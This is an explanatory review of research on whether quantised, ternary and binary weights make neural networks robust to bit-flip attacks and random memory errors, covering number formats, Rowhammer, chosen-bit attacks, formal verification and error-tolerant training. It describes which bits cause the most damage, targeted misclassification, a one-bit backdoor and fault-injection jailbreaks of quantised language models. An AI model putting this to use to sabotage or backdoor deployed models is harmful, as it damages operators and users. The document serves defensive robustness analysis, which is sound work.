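# Does limiting weight values protect neural networks against bit-flip attacks? Quantisation, binarisation and the evidence

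## Weights, number formats and bit flips: the background and the claim

A bit-flip attack damages a neural network by changing a few of the bits that store it in memory, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The attacker does not change the program or its inputs. Since 2019 researchers have argued that a network is harder to damage this way if its numbers come from a small set of possible values, because flipping one bit then cannot turn a small number into an enormous one.

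Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights, sums the products, adds another learned number called a bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result before passing it on. The weights normally stay fixed after training. The operator loads them into memory once and uses that copy for every request, so a single flipped bit affects every later input until someone reloads the model.

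### How memory stores a weight

Most networks learn their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are scientific notation in binary. One bit s gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent e and 23 bits give a fraction m. The number is then (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + m/2²³). Some bits affect the value far more than others. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of 0.15625, or 1.25 × 2⁻³. Flipping a fraction bit may change this number only in the sixth decimal place, but flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, which has 38 digits. A weight that large dominates the sums its layer computes.

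Quantisation replaces these numbers with short integer codes, commonly of 8 or 4 bits, and a scale factor shared by a group of weights. Each weight's value is its code times the scale factor. The group may be a whole layer, one channel of it or, in formats for language models, a block of consecutive weights. A common method sets the scale factor to the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 127 (for 8 bits) or 7 (for 4 bits), then rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of it. The codes are stored in two's complement, where the top bit of an 8-bit code counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32 and so on down to 1. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which flipping the top bit turns the code 85 into −43. That change of 128 steps is the largest that one flip can make in this format. In the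 paper's 4-bit example, one flip can turn the code −1 into 7, −5, −3 or −2, depending on the bit, and the jump to 7 changes the answer of a toy network.

Eight-bit floating point fits the sign, exponent and fraction into one byte, commonly with four exponent bits and three fraction bits. In that layout, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.15625 into 40. This is 256 times the original, though far smaller than the 38-digit number the same flip produces in 32-bit floating point. Ternary weights take only the values −1, 0 and +1 times a shared magnitude, and a plain encoding uses two bits for each. Binarisation restricts weights the most. Each weight is plus or minus a shared magnitude and is stored in one bit, so a flip can only reverse its sign.

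Models described as 8-bit or binary rarely use that format for every parameter. Biases, normalisation weights (which rescale the signals between layers) and scale factors usually stay in 16 or 32 bits, because rounding them reduces accuracy and they take up little room. These are the high-precision tensors. A tensor is a block of numbers that the software handles as one unit. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) examined six convolutional networks, a design common in image and sound recognition, in which the 8-bit tensors held between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits. The first layer of the binary network that Hong and colleagues tested was also not binarised.

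### Random errors and chosen bits

Bits in memory can flip by accident or through an attack. Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, which leaks, so the hardware has to rewrite it many times a second. Cosmic radiation can upset a cell. Cells also weaken with age, and the weakest ones fail more often when memory runs below its rated voltage to save power. Ordinary software can cause flips through a fault called Rowhammer, in which rapid, repeated access to one row of cells drains charge from nearby rows until some of their bits flip. Only certain cells are vulnerable, and they differ from chip to chip. Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits so that it can repair or at least detect a small number of flips, but Rowhammer sometimes causes more flips in one place than the common codes can handle.

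Attackers can also flip bits without relying on faulty memory cells. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) lists malicious software with operating-system privileges, compromised firmware and peripherals that write to memory directly. An attacker with such access can choose which bits to flip.

In a chosen-bit attack, the attacker selects bits for the harm that flipping them does, so a few flips can do far more damage than many random errors. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, compared the two on an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 93 million weight bits, using ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than 1%, while flipping 13 chosen bits lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%.

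Not all malicious attackers can choose which bits they flip. Hong and colleagues distinguish a "surgical" attacker, who can flip a bit at an intended location, from a "blind" one, who causes flips without controlling where they land. They also classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows at least part of the model's structure and weights, and a black-box attacker knows neither. Knowing the weights gives a blind attacker almost no advantage, because he cannot choose which ones to change. Most chosen-bit attacks assume a surgical white-box attacker who also has a batch of test data and uses it to compute gradients, which measure how strongly the model's error responds to each bit. Abumandour and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture but none of the weights.

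Attacks can also be untargeted, ruining accuracy in general, or targeted, producing a particular wrong output while leaving the rest working. In *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) flipped 27 of the 88 million bits in a ResNet-18, which made it label every picture of a hen as a goose while still classifying 59.35% of other images correctly. An operator will probably notice a general collapse in accuracy, but a targeted error like this could go unnoticed for a long time.

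### What a flip count measures

Researchers usually count the bit flips needed to reduce a model to chance accuracy, the score it would get by always predicting the most common class. Chance accuracy is 10% on CIFAR-10 (a small image benchmark with ten categories), 0.1% on ImageNet and 25% on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam for language models). *RA-BNN* (Rakin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) defines robustness itself as this number of flips.

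The number of flips is a convenient measure, but it leaves out most of what decides whether an attack succeeds in practice. Some flips are much harder to achieve than others. Abumandour and colleagues calculated the odds for an attacker who has searched 1 GiB of memory on a module where only one bit in 100 million can flip. The chance of flipping one exact bit was 0.26%, but the chance of flipping any bit in a set of suitable tensors was at least 94.8%. Both count as one flip. Memory layout can also limit the number of flips. In the Rowhammer attack of *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021), the number of flips could not exceed the number of memory pages (the fixed-size chunks in which an operating system hands out memory) that the model filled. Binarisation defeated that attack by shrinking the model so that it filled fewer pages.

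The flip count also depends on the search procedure. When Rakin, He and Fan attacked the same 8-bit ResNet-20 five times with different samples of images, they needed anywhere from 7 to 17 flips, and a better search might have found a shorter list. Published counts are therefore upper limits on the number of flips an attacker needs. They also don't measure the clean accuracy (accuracy before any attack) lost to the defence, the harm to a model that ends up badly degraded but above chance, or the effect of targeted attacks. For random errors, the count is the wrong measure because flips occur at some rate per stored bit. A model with an eighth of the bits therefore suffers about an eighth of the flips, regardless of how much harm each flip does.

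### The claim and its history

The argument for limiting weight values is that a smaller range reduces the harm each bit flip can do, so an attacker needs more flips to cause the same harm. Hong and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in full-precision image classifiers and traced the damage to sudden spikes in a weight's value, nearly all of them from exponent bits. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, and one flip can raise it by at most 128 steps, so, in their words, "the attacker only can cause restricted increases in a model parameter". T-BFA, published a year later, also calls quantised networks more robust "due to limited value range per weight".

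Hong and colleagues proposed quantisation and binarisation as defences in 2019 and tested both on one small digit recogniser, with encouraging results. They also warned that such measures "cannot deter practical hardware fault attacks in the general case". The 13-flip attack on an 8-bit ResNet-18, published the same year, supported that warning.

Binarisation returned in 2020 as a defence against that attack. According to *ZeBRA* (2021), a later attack paper, the reasoning was that the search tended to flip top bits, which turned small weights into large ones, for instance a code of 0 into one of magnitude 128. The attack can't do this if no weight is small and none can become large. He, Rakin and colleagues (2020), in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, trained networks with binary weights from the start. They also tried a milder version, piece-wise clustering,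 which uses a penalty during training to push the weights towards one positive and one negative cluster. They reported that the attack then needed 19.3 times as many flips on one network and 480.1 times as many on another. The following year, RA-BNN binarised both the weights and the signals that pass between layers.

Two later papers challenge this reasoning. Galil and colleagues concentrated on sign bits in full-precision models, though in language models they also tried exponent bits and found that those could do even more harm. Two well-chosen sign flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, by 99.8%, although a sign flip leaves the size of a weight unchanged and Hong and colleagues had judged it too small a change to do severe damage. For many networks, even 100,000 random sign flips did no consistent harm. The finding matters for binary networks because flipping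 a binary weight reverses its sign. It does not carry over directly, because their attack targets unusually large weights in the early layers and a group of binary weights has none, but Galil and colleagues still list binarisation among the defences their method gets around. Abumandour and colleagues do not dispute the argument about quantised weights, but point out that the limit on values does not cover the high-precision tensors, so the protection holds only for flips spread over all the parameter bits.

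### Three claims that go by one name

"Quantisation protects against bit flips" can mean three things. The tolerance claim is that random errors do less damage to a quantised model than to a floating-point one. The effort claim is that an attacker who chooses which bits to flip must flip more of them. The prevention claim is that the attacker cannot reach his goal with any number of flips he could realistically produce.

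A network that tolerates random bit flips may still fail after a few chosen ones, because it can have millions of harmless bits and a few fatal ones. Thirteen chosen flips ruined the same 8-bit ResNet-18 that withstood a hundred random ones. A defence that multiplies the number of flips an attacker needs may also fail to prevent the attack, because a large multiple of a very small number can still be small. Whether a twentyfold increase matters depends on how many flips the attacker can place, which depends on the machine and the attacker's access to it.

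Papers tend to blur these readings. RA-BNN describes its network as "completely defending" against the attack on ImageNet, on the evidence that 5,000 flips brought accuracy down from 60.9% to about 37%. The network survived by the flip-count measure, since its accuracy never came near chance, but its users would have lost almost two-fifths of the accuracy they started with. The result is good evidence that the network takes more flips to break, but not that it is completely defended.

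Each kind of evidence bears on only some of these claims. Calculation gives an exact limit on how far one flip can move one weight, but not the effect on the network's output. Formal proof can cover every possible flip for a stated set of inputs and a stated number of flipped bits. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as networks grow, and Zhang and colleagues ran their verifier on networks with between 30 and 5,120 hidden neurons. Experiments with random errors measure tolerance well but will usually miss a handful of fatal bits among millions. In experiments where the attacker chooses the bits, one success can refute a claim of prevention. A failed attack shows only that this search failed, and is weak evidence for the defence unless someone has also tried an adaptive attack, one redesigned with knowledge of the defence. Demonstrations on real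 hardware establish that an attack is possible on a particular machine with a particular kind of access, but a failure there may be due more to the memory chip than to the number format.

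## What calculation and formal proof show about a single flip

The number format and the other weights that share a weight's scale factor determine how far one flip can move it. The example used here is a weight of 0.05 in a layer whose largest weight is 0.5. All the figures given for it are calculated, not measured.

### One weight in every format

In 32-bit floating point, a weight of 0.05 is stored as 1.6 × 2⁻⁵. Every number between −2 and 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit. Flipping that bit to 1 adds 128 to the exponent, which turns 0.05 into 1.6 × 2¹²³, or about 1.7 × 10³⁷. The standard 16-bit format has five exponent bits instead of eight, so the same flip adds only 16 to the exponent and gives about 3,277. But a shorter format is not always safer. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps all eight exponent bits and shortens the fraction instead, so the flip again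 turns 0.05 into about 1.7 × 10³⁷.

A flip in an integer code has a far smaller effect. With 8 bits, the layer's scale factor is 0.5/127, or about 0.0039, and the code nearest to 0.05 is 13. Flipping the top bit changes 13 to −115, so the weight moves by about 0.50, to −0.45. With 4 bits, the scale factor is 0.5/7, or about 0.071, and the nearest code is 1. Flipping the top bit changes 1 to −7, so the weight moves by about 0.57, to −0.5.

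The general rule is short. Number the bits of a b-bit code from 0 at the low end. Bit k is worth 2ᵏ (the top bit is worth −2ᵇ⁻¹), and a flip adds or removes that amount whatever the other bits are. With a scale factor s, the weight moves by s × 2ᵏ. *SANAI* (2026), a proposal for hiding error-correcting bits inside a model's own weights, relies on the same rule. If M is the largest absolute weight in the group, s is M/(2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1), and the top bit moves a weight by

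M × 2ᵇ⁻¹ / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1).

That is 1.01 M at 8 bits and 1.14 M at 4 bits. The limit therefore depends almost entirely on the largest weight in the group rather than on the number of bits.

Storing a weight in fewer integer bits makes the average flip change it more. Flipping one bit of the 4-bit code moves the weight by 0.07, 0.14, 0.29 or 0.57, an average of about 0.27. Flipping one bit of the 8-bit code moves it by between 0.004 and 0.50, an average of about 0.13, and five of the eight bits move it less than the lowest bit of the 4-bit code does. The average for a b-bit code is s × (2ᵇ − 1)/b, or roughly 2M/b, so halving the number of bits about doubles it. A 4-bit weight also has half as many bits that can flip, so the two effects nearly cancel if errors strike every stored bit at the same rate. Having fewer bits gives no such protection against an attacker who chooses which bit to flip,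 because he will choose the top one, which moves the 4-bit weight slightly further than the 8-bit weight.

Giving each small block of weights its own scale factor does help. If the largest weight in a 4-bit block is 0.1 instead of 0.5, flipping the top bit changes a weight by only 0.11. Real 4-bit formats often use small blocks, so a difference between a 4-bit and an 8-bit model may be due to block size as much as to the number of bits.

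A bit flip in a binary layer can only change a weight's sign, so it moves the weight by twice the layer's shared magnitude. With a magnitude of 0.05, the move is 0.1. Binarisation helps here because the magnitude is small. With a magnitude of 0.5, the move would be 1.0, twice as far as in the 8-bit layer. A binary layer also has no unusually large weights to stretch the range for the rest. Ternary weights with a magnitude of 0.05 behave much like binary ones. In two's complement, flipping the top bit of +0.05 moves it by 0.1, and flipping the low bit moves it by 0.05.

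In eight-bit floating point, the scale factor changes which bits are dangerous. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) recommends E4M3, a layout with four exponent bits, for weights. Its largest value is 448, and the software usually picks a scale factor that puts the largest weight at or near that value. In the example the scale factor is 0.5/448, so 0.05 becomes 44.8, which is rounded to 44, or 1.375 × 2⁵. The top exponent bit of 44 is already 1, so flipping it divides the weight by 256. That brings the weight close to zero, a change of only 0.05. The worst bit to flip in this weight is the second-lowest exponent bit, which multiplies the weight by 4 and changes it by 0.15. Without a scale factor, the top exponent bit would be the worst one to flip, as it was for 0.15625.

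The table shows how far one flip moves the weight of 0.05 in each format.

| Format | Largest move | Average over bit positions |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 1.7 × 10³⁷ | 5.3 × 10³⁵ |
| 16-bit floating point | 3,277 | 205 |
| 8-bit floating point (E4M3, scaled) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 8-bit integer | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 4-bit integer | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Ternary, magnitude 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Binary, magnitude 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

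The E4M3 row makes the format look slightly safer than it is. Weights smaller than about 1/224 of the largest have a 0 in the top exponent bit, and a flip there can make one of them as large as the largest weight in the layer. A sign flip on the largest weight moves it by 1.0, twice the limit for an 8-bit integer. Even so, the low average fits one measurement. In *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025) found 8-bit floating point harder to attack than 8-bit or 4-bit integers.

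E4M3 also has a code for NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation. Limits on values don't cover NaN, and integer codes have no equivalent. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, lists 448 as the hexadecimal code 7E and NaN as 7F, which differ only in the lowest bit. If a layer is scaled so that its largest weight is exactly 448, flipping that weight's lowest bit turns it into NaN. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the fault spreads through the later layers unless the software filters it out. An operator would notice this quickly, but the model would be useless until someone reloaded it.

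### From one weight to the model's answer

A neuron computes the sum z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b from inputs x, weights w and bias b. If a flip changes wᵢ by δ, the sum changes by exactly δ × xᵢ. The flip has no effect on requests for which xᵢ is zero, which is common because many networks pass each sum through ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU also never enlarges a change. With an input of 2, the top-bit flips worked out above would shift the sum by about 1.0 in the 8-bit layer, by 0.2 in the binary layer and by 3.4 × 10³⁷ in the 32-bit layer.

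In the worst case, the effects of flips in different weights of one layer add up. If each flip moves its weight by at most D and no input is larger than X, then n flips shift the layer's sums by at most n × D × X. D is about 0.50 for the 8-bit layer in the example and 0.1 for the binary one, so an attacker would need about five times as many flips in the binary layer to push one sum equally far. This is the arithmetic behind the effort claim. The factor is roughly M divided by twice the binary magnitude, and it grows if the 8-bit layer has a few very large weights. A fivefold increase is far below the 480-fold increase that He, Rakin and colleagues reported for one binary network, so the limit on each weight is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

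Two flips in different layers can do little separately but more together, because their effects do not simply add. Suppose one weight w feeds another weight v in the next layer, so that an input x contributes v × w × x to the output. If flips change w by δ and v by ε, the contribution becomes (v + ε)(w + δ)x. The change is vδx + εwx + εδx, and the last term appears only when both flips happen.

Limiting how far each weight can move also doesn't limit the model's behaviour, because later layers can amplify a change. If each of ten later layers could at worst triple it, the guaranteed limit on the output would be 59,049 times larger than the limit at the first sum. Real changes usually partly cancel on the way, but a guaranteed limit has to cover the case where they don't. A classifier's answer also depends only on which output is largest, so a change can alter the answer if it exceeds the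 gap between the top two scores. In the 4-bit toy network of Zhang and colleagues, that gap was 0.143, and the weight's jump from −1 to 7 raised the losing score by 1.143.

Weights also differ greatly in importance. *SANAI* estimated the damage an attack could do through each weight of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and this damage was concentrated in the top 1% of weights. In *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, Li and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden malicious behaviour in quantised image classifiers by flipping just one bit, with no loss of normal accuracy on average.

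### Proving that no flip changes an answer

Calculating how a flip changes one weight doesn't show what the network will do, so Zhang and colleagues built BFAVerifier, a program that checks the whole network. The user supplies a quantised network, a set of inputs and the class the network should assign to them. The program tries to prove that the network will choose that class for every input in the set and every flip the attacker is allowed to make. The set may be one image, or all images whose pixels differ from it by no more than a small fixed amount. The attacker may flip up to one, two or four bits, all in the same parameter. Zhang and colleagues justify this restriction on the grounds that it is difficult to flip several intended bits with Rowhammer.

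The obvious method is to make each flip in turn and check the altered network. A network with K parameters of 8 bits has 8K possible single flips, so this takes 8K runs of the checking tool, DeepPoly. Each run analyses a whole set of inputs at once. DeepPoly computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value and uses them to compute the bounds for the next layer. If the bounds show that the correct class's score stays above every other score, the altered network is safe for all the inputs in the set. If the ranges overlap, the result is "unknown", because the bounds may be too loose.

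BFAVerifier saves most of those runs by checking all the flips of one parameter together:

1. For each parameter, it finds the range of values that the allowed flips can produce. It splits this into a negative and a positive part, because a range that includes both signs gives looser bounds. For the 4-bit code −1, this means the range from −5 to −1 and the single value 7.
2. It treats the parameter as an unknown number somewhere in that range and computes bounds for the whole network, much as DeepPoly does for unknown inputs. If the correct class still wins, the parameter is safe against all of those flips at once.
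3. If the result is "unknown", it halves the range and tries each half again, down to single values if necessary.
4. It collects the parameters that remain unproved and writes the question as a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. One yes-or-no variable stands for each possible flipped value, and exactly one of them must be "yes". A standard solver then searches for an input and a flip that together change the class.

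If the solver shows that no solution exists, the network is proved safe for those inputs. If it finds a solution, that solution is a counterexample. For networks that use ReLU, the method always reaches the right answer if it has enough time. For some smoother functions, such as the sigmoid, only the first three steps apply, and they can prove safety but not find a counterexample. On the 8-bit networks in one comparison, checking flips together took about 15 hours of GPU time, while checking them one by one took 488 hours.

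Zhang and colleagues tested twelve small networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The networks had three or five hidden layers of 10, 30 or 50 neurons, and about 8,300 to 52,500 parameters stored as 4-bit or 8-bit codes. The program settled all 2,160 questions, in many cases by showing that a harmful flip exists. They give a full breakdown for six 8-bit networks, each tested on 20 unaltered images with one flip allowed. A single flip could change the network's answer in 69 of these 120 cases, even though at least 99.2% of the parameters in each network were provably safe.

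This is direct evidence that limiting values to 8-bit integers does not prevent harm from one chosen flip. The harm is small, however. The attacker may choose a different flip for each image, and a counterexample shows only that the network gets that image wrong, not how many other images the same flip affects. Ruining a classifier's overall accuracy usually takes more flips.

The other test used ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each input is a whole region of possible encounters, and a rule gives the right advice for that region, such as "strong right" if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. This is a harder test than a single image, because one bad point anywhere in the region counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues took 55 pairs, each made up of an 8-bit network and a rule it provably obeyed before any flip, and checked each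 pair against up to one, two and four flipped bits in one parameter. In these 165 checks, the program found a harmful flip in 133, proved 14 safe and ran out of time on 18.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger networks tend to be more robust. Their results for networks with three or five layers of 100 neurons support this. Of 720 questions, the program proved 612 safe, found a harmful flip in only 20, and left 88 unresolved after an hour. But the smaller networks don't consistently follow the pattern. With five layers of 30 neurons, no single flip changed any of the 20 answers, while with five layers of 50 neurons, every answer could be changed by a single flip.

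They also conclude that networks with fewer bits tend to be more robust, which seems to contradict the calculation for 4-bit and 8-bit integers, but their evidence is thin. On the networks with 100 neurons per layer, the program found harmful flips in 7 of 360 questions at 4 bits and in 13 of 360 at 8 bits. Another of their experiments slightly favours 8 bits. They sampled parameters from 28 networks and, with the images unchanged, proved 99.03% of the sampled parameters safe against single flips at 8 bits and 98.55% at 4 bits. The 8-bit share was also a little higher in every other setting they tried. An unproved parameter may still be safe, so neither comparison is decisive, but together they give no good reason to think that going from 8 bits to 4 protects a network.

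The proofs also do not cover the high-precision tensors. Zhang and colleagues quantised the biases with the same codes as the weights, and they assumed that the attacker cannot alter the scale factors.

### How far this is from a language model

Of the larger networks, only those with 100 neurons per layer could be fully verified within an hour. Zhang and colleagues report that answering one question about a network with three layers of 512 neurons and 1.2 million parameters took around 14 hours. The experiments on networks with up to 5,120 hidden neurons covered only samples of their parameters.

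Verifying a network against attacks on more than one parameter is harder still. The smallest digit network has about 66,000 possible single flips at 8 bits, but about 2.2 billion ways to flip one bit in each of two parameters. The equations also become more complex. If only the inputs are unknown, each layer multiplies them by fixed weights, but if the weights are unknown too, unknowns multiply each other, as in the εδx term above. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that verification is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real-number solution, which researchers believe is harder than the NP-complete problems. This holds even for networks with no non-linear functions, and even if each weight can vary only within a very narrow range. The proof concerns weights that can take any value in a range,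 while a flip has only a few possible results, so it does not contradict the NP-completeness result of Zhang and colleagues. It does mean that narrowing the range of each weight is not enough to make verification easy in general.

A language model with 8 billion weights has over 60,000 times as many parameters as the largest network that BFAVerifier could usually handle within an hour. The first three steps took about 6 milliseconds per parameter for a single image and a single flip. At that speed, checking 8 billion parameters for one prompt would take about a year and a half on one GPU, and the real time would certainly be longer because bounds for a language model take longer to compute than bounds for the digit network. Language models also multiply signals by other signals, not only by weights, and the method has no bounds for that. It is also much harder to say what a proof should establish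 for a language model than for a digit recogniser. For a digit recogniser, it is enough that one class keeps the highest score for a small set of images, but a language model writes long texts in response to almost any prompt, and many different texts may be acceptable.

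## Experiments with random and single-bit errors

In a floating-point image classifier, roughly half of the parameters contain a bit that does serious damage when it flips alone. Hong and colleagues found this in 2019 by flipping bits one at a time in 19 classifiers and measuring accuracy after each flip. They counted a parameter as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could reduce the model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. In 18 of the 19 models, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. The researchers tried every bit in eight small models that read MNIST digits. The same search on one large model would have taken about 942 days, so for the others they tried only exponent bits and used a tenth of the test images. For ImageNet models, they narrowed the search further to the top exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen parameters.

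The share is close to half because of ReLU. A flip that makes a negative weight enormous usually makes the neuron's sum hugely negative, and ReLU replaces that sum with zero. In the one model whose activation function lets negative sums through, 99% of the parameters were vulnerable. Flips in the top exponent bit caused most of the damage. In the five models for which Hong and colleagues give the direction of the flips, every damaging flip turned a 0 into a 1.

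A random bit flip in VGG16, a large ImageNet classifier, therefore has at least a 1.3% chance of doing this much damage. That is high enough for an attacker to succeed without being able to choose which bits flip. Hong and colleagues simulated such an attacker, using records of which cells flip under Rowhammer in 12 memory set-ups. They ran 25 attacks on VGG16 for each set-up, and on average 15.6 succeeded.

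Their evidence on quantisation comes from a single digit recogniser, LeNet-5. In floating point, 49% of its parameters were vulnerable. With 8-bit weights, none were, and clean accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 99.0%. With binary weights, 1% were vulnerable, nearly all of them in the last layer and in the first, which stayed in floating point. Zhang and colleagues did find harmful single flips in 8-bit digit networks, but they counted a flip as harmful if it changed the answer for just one image, whereas the LeNet-5 test required the model to lose a tenth of its accuracy.

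Limiting the signals between layers, without changing the weights, also reduced vulnerability. When Hong and colleagues capped each neuron's output at 6, the share of vulnerable parameters in another digit network fell from 50% to 1.4% with no loss of accuracy. The same cap on AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, cut the share from 47% to 2.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 56.5% to 39.8%. Setting the cap at each layer's normal maximum preserved AlexNet's accuracy and left 5.3% of its parameters vulnerable. The benefit seems to come from stopping one huge number from spreading through the network, which short integer codes also do.

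### The average effect of many errors

When errors strike many bits at once, the average damage per flip matters more than the worst case. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, calculate it for a neuron whose stored bits each flip independently with probability p. If p is small, the expected squared error in the neuron's sum is approximately

p × s² × (4ᵇ − 1)/3 × (x₁² + x₂² + …)

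for b-bit integer codes with scale factor s and inputs x. For binary weights of magnitude m, 4m² takes the place of s² × (4ᵇ − 1)/3. In floating point the exponent bits dominate the error.

Bacellar and colleagues conclude that lower precision makes a network more resilient, and report that their experiments on small networks for low-power devices support this. Their formula supports the conclusion for moving from floating point to integers, and for binary weights if the magnitude is small. The formula does not support it for moving from 8 bits to 4, because their ranking of integer formats leaves out the scale factor. With both formats scaled to the same largest weight M, the formula gives 1.35 M² per weight at 8 bits and 1.73 M² at 4 bits, before multiplying by p and the squared input.

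### Low-voltage memory and the choice of quantisation scheme

The most thorough experiments with random errors come from research on saving energy. Neural-network chips keep weights in SRAM, a fast on-chip memory that uses less energy at lower voltage. Below a certain voltage some cells fail, and the error rate rises exponentially as the voltage drops further. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues estimate in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) that if a network could tolerate errors in 1% of its bits, lowering the voltage would save about 30% of the SRAM's energy. Common error-correcting codes can't handle that rate, because they correct only one error per word and 13.5% of 64-bit words would contain at least two.

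In Stutz and colleagues' error model, every bit of every weight has the same independent chance p of flipping. Cells that fail at one voltage also fail at every lower voltage. Their main test network classifies CIFAR-10 images and has 5.5 million weights, or 44 million bits at 8 bits per weight. An error rate of 0.5% therefore flips about 220,000 bits. They quantised all the parameters, including biases and normalisation weights, but injected no errors into the scale factors. Each result is an average over 50 random error patterns.

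They first compared ways of turning weights into 8-bit codes. The methods had almost the same clean accuracy but very different accuracy under errors. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| 8-bit scheme | Clean accuracy | 0.05% of bits flipped | 0.5% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale factor for the whole network | 95.4% | 14.0% | 9.3% |
| One scale factor per layer | 95.6% | 94.5% | 75.2% |
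| Range fitted to each layer's smallest and largest weight | 95.6% | 93.5% | 59.2% |
| Unsigned codes | 95.6% | 93.0% | 83.0% |
| Rounding to the nearest code instead of truncating | 95.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% |

The first change makes the largest difference, because with a single scale factor the largest weight in the network determines how far a flip can move a weight in every layer. Fitting the range more tightly, which should have helped further, made the results worse at first because the top bit of a signed code no longer matches the weight's sign once the range is not centred on zero. Using unsigned codes fixes this.

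Rounding matters even more at 4 bits. A 4-bit network with truncated weights reached 94.2% clean accuracy but fell to chance when 0.05% of its bits flipped. With rounding, it kept 92.3% accuracy when 0.5% flipped. Bit width alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a network tolerates errors.

### What clipping and training on errors add

Weight clipping keeps every weight between −w and w throughout training, for some small limit w. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues introduced it in *On Mitigating Random and Adversarial Bit Errors* (2020) to narrow the quantisation range, so that a bit flip would change a weight by less.

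The 2021 paper shows that this explanation is incomplete. If all of a network's weights shrink by the same factor, its decisions usually stay the same, and so does the size of each error relative to the weight it hits. Clipping increased the average relative error, yet the network tolerated errors far better. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Training pushes a classifier towards high confidence, which requires large weighted sums. When clipping keeps every weight small, those sums have to come from many weights, so each one matters less.

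They tested this with label smoothing, which trains a network to be only 90% confident in the right answer. With 1% of bits flipped, an unclipped network scored 68.0% and a clipped one 86.9%. Adding label smoothing to the clipped network lowered its score to 70.6%, although its weights were under the same limit. This is strong evidence that a narrow weight range helps mainly by changing what the network learns. Quantising a finished model doesn't limit its weights during training, so it can't be expected to bring the same benefit.

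A further measure is to train on random errors. At each step, the program computes the gradient twice, once with the clean weights and once after flipping a fresh random set of bits, and updates the weights using both. The next table shows what each measure adds. In the "per layer" rows, each layer has its own limit, because weights are naturally much larger in some layers than in others.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | 1% of bits flipped | 1.5% of bits flipped |
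|---|---|---|---|
| Best 8-bit scheme, no clipping | 95.7% | 68.0% | 31.4% |
| One clipping limit | 95.2% | 91.1% | 87.8% |
| Clipping per layer | 95.0% | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Clipping per layer, trained on 1% errors | 95.4% | 93.6% | 93.0% |
| The same with 4-bit weights | 95.2% | 93.4% | 92.5% |

Clipping accounts for most of the gain in robustness, and the combined methods lower clean accuracy by 0.3 percentage points at 8 bits. Clipping too tightly lowers it further, to 92.9% with the tightest limit in the 8-bit comparison. The 4-bit network does slightly worse than the 8-bit one, even though the same error rate flips only half as many of its bits.

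The errors have to be redrawn at random throughout training. A network trained on one fixed pattern, with 2.5% of bits flipped, scored 92.1% on that pattern but 85.9% when only 1% of bits flipped, all of them from the same pattern. A version with clipped weights scored 38.4% on new patterns at the 2.5% rate. Networks trained on random errors did much better on error maps measured from real chips. One scored 92.7% on a chip where about 1.1% of bits failed, even though the failures clustered in columns.

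These results come from small images and small networks. On TinyImageNet, a harder benchmark, training on errors helped less, and ordinary 8-bit quantisation lost more than 7 percentage points of accuracy when 0.001% of bits flipped. Networks tolerate errors in the signals between layers less well than errors in weights. Flipping 0.5% of the signal bits cut the accuracy of a clipped CIFAR-10 network to 78.4%.

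### Random errors in language models

Unquantised language models are fragile at error rates millions of times lower. *RangeGuard* (2026), a proposal for error correction, includes a baseline test of Llama-3.1 in bfloat16. Accuracy on a four-way multiple-choice test dropped noticeably when one bit in 10 billion flipped, in weights and signals alike. At one in a billion, every run scored no better than guessing. ResNet-50 was essentially unaffected at that rate but collapsed in most runs at one in 10 million.

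Much of this difference is due to model size. A 16-bit model with 8 billion weights has 128 billion weight bits, so one error per billion bits means 128 flips. ResNet-50 has about 410 million weight bits, so the same rate means less than one flip on average. A language model therefore needs a format that tolerates far more flips than an image classifier's to keep working in the same memory.

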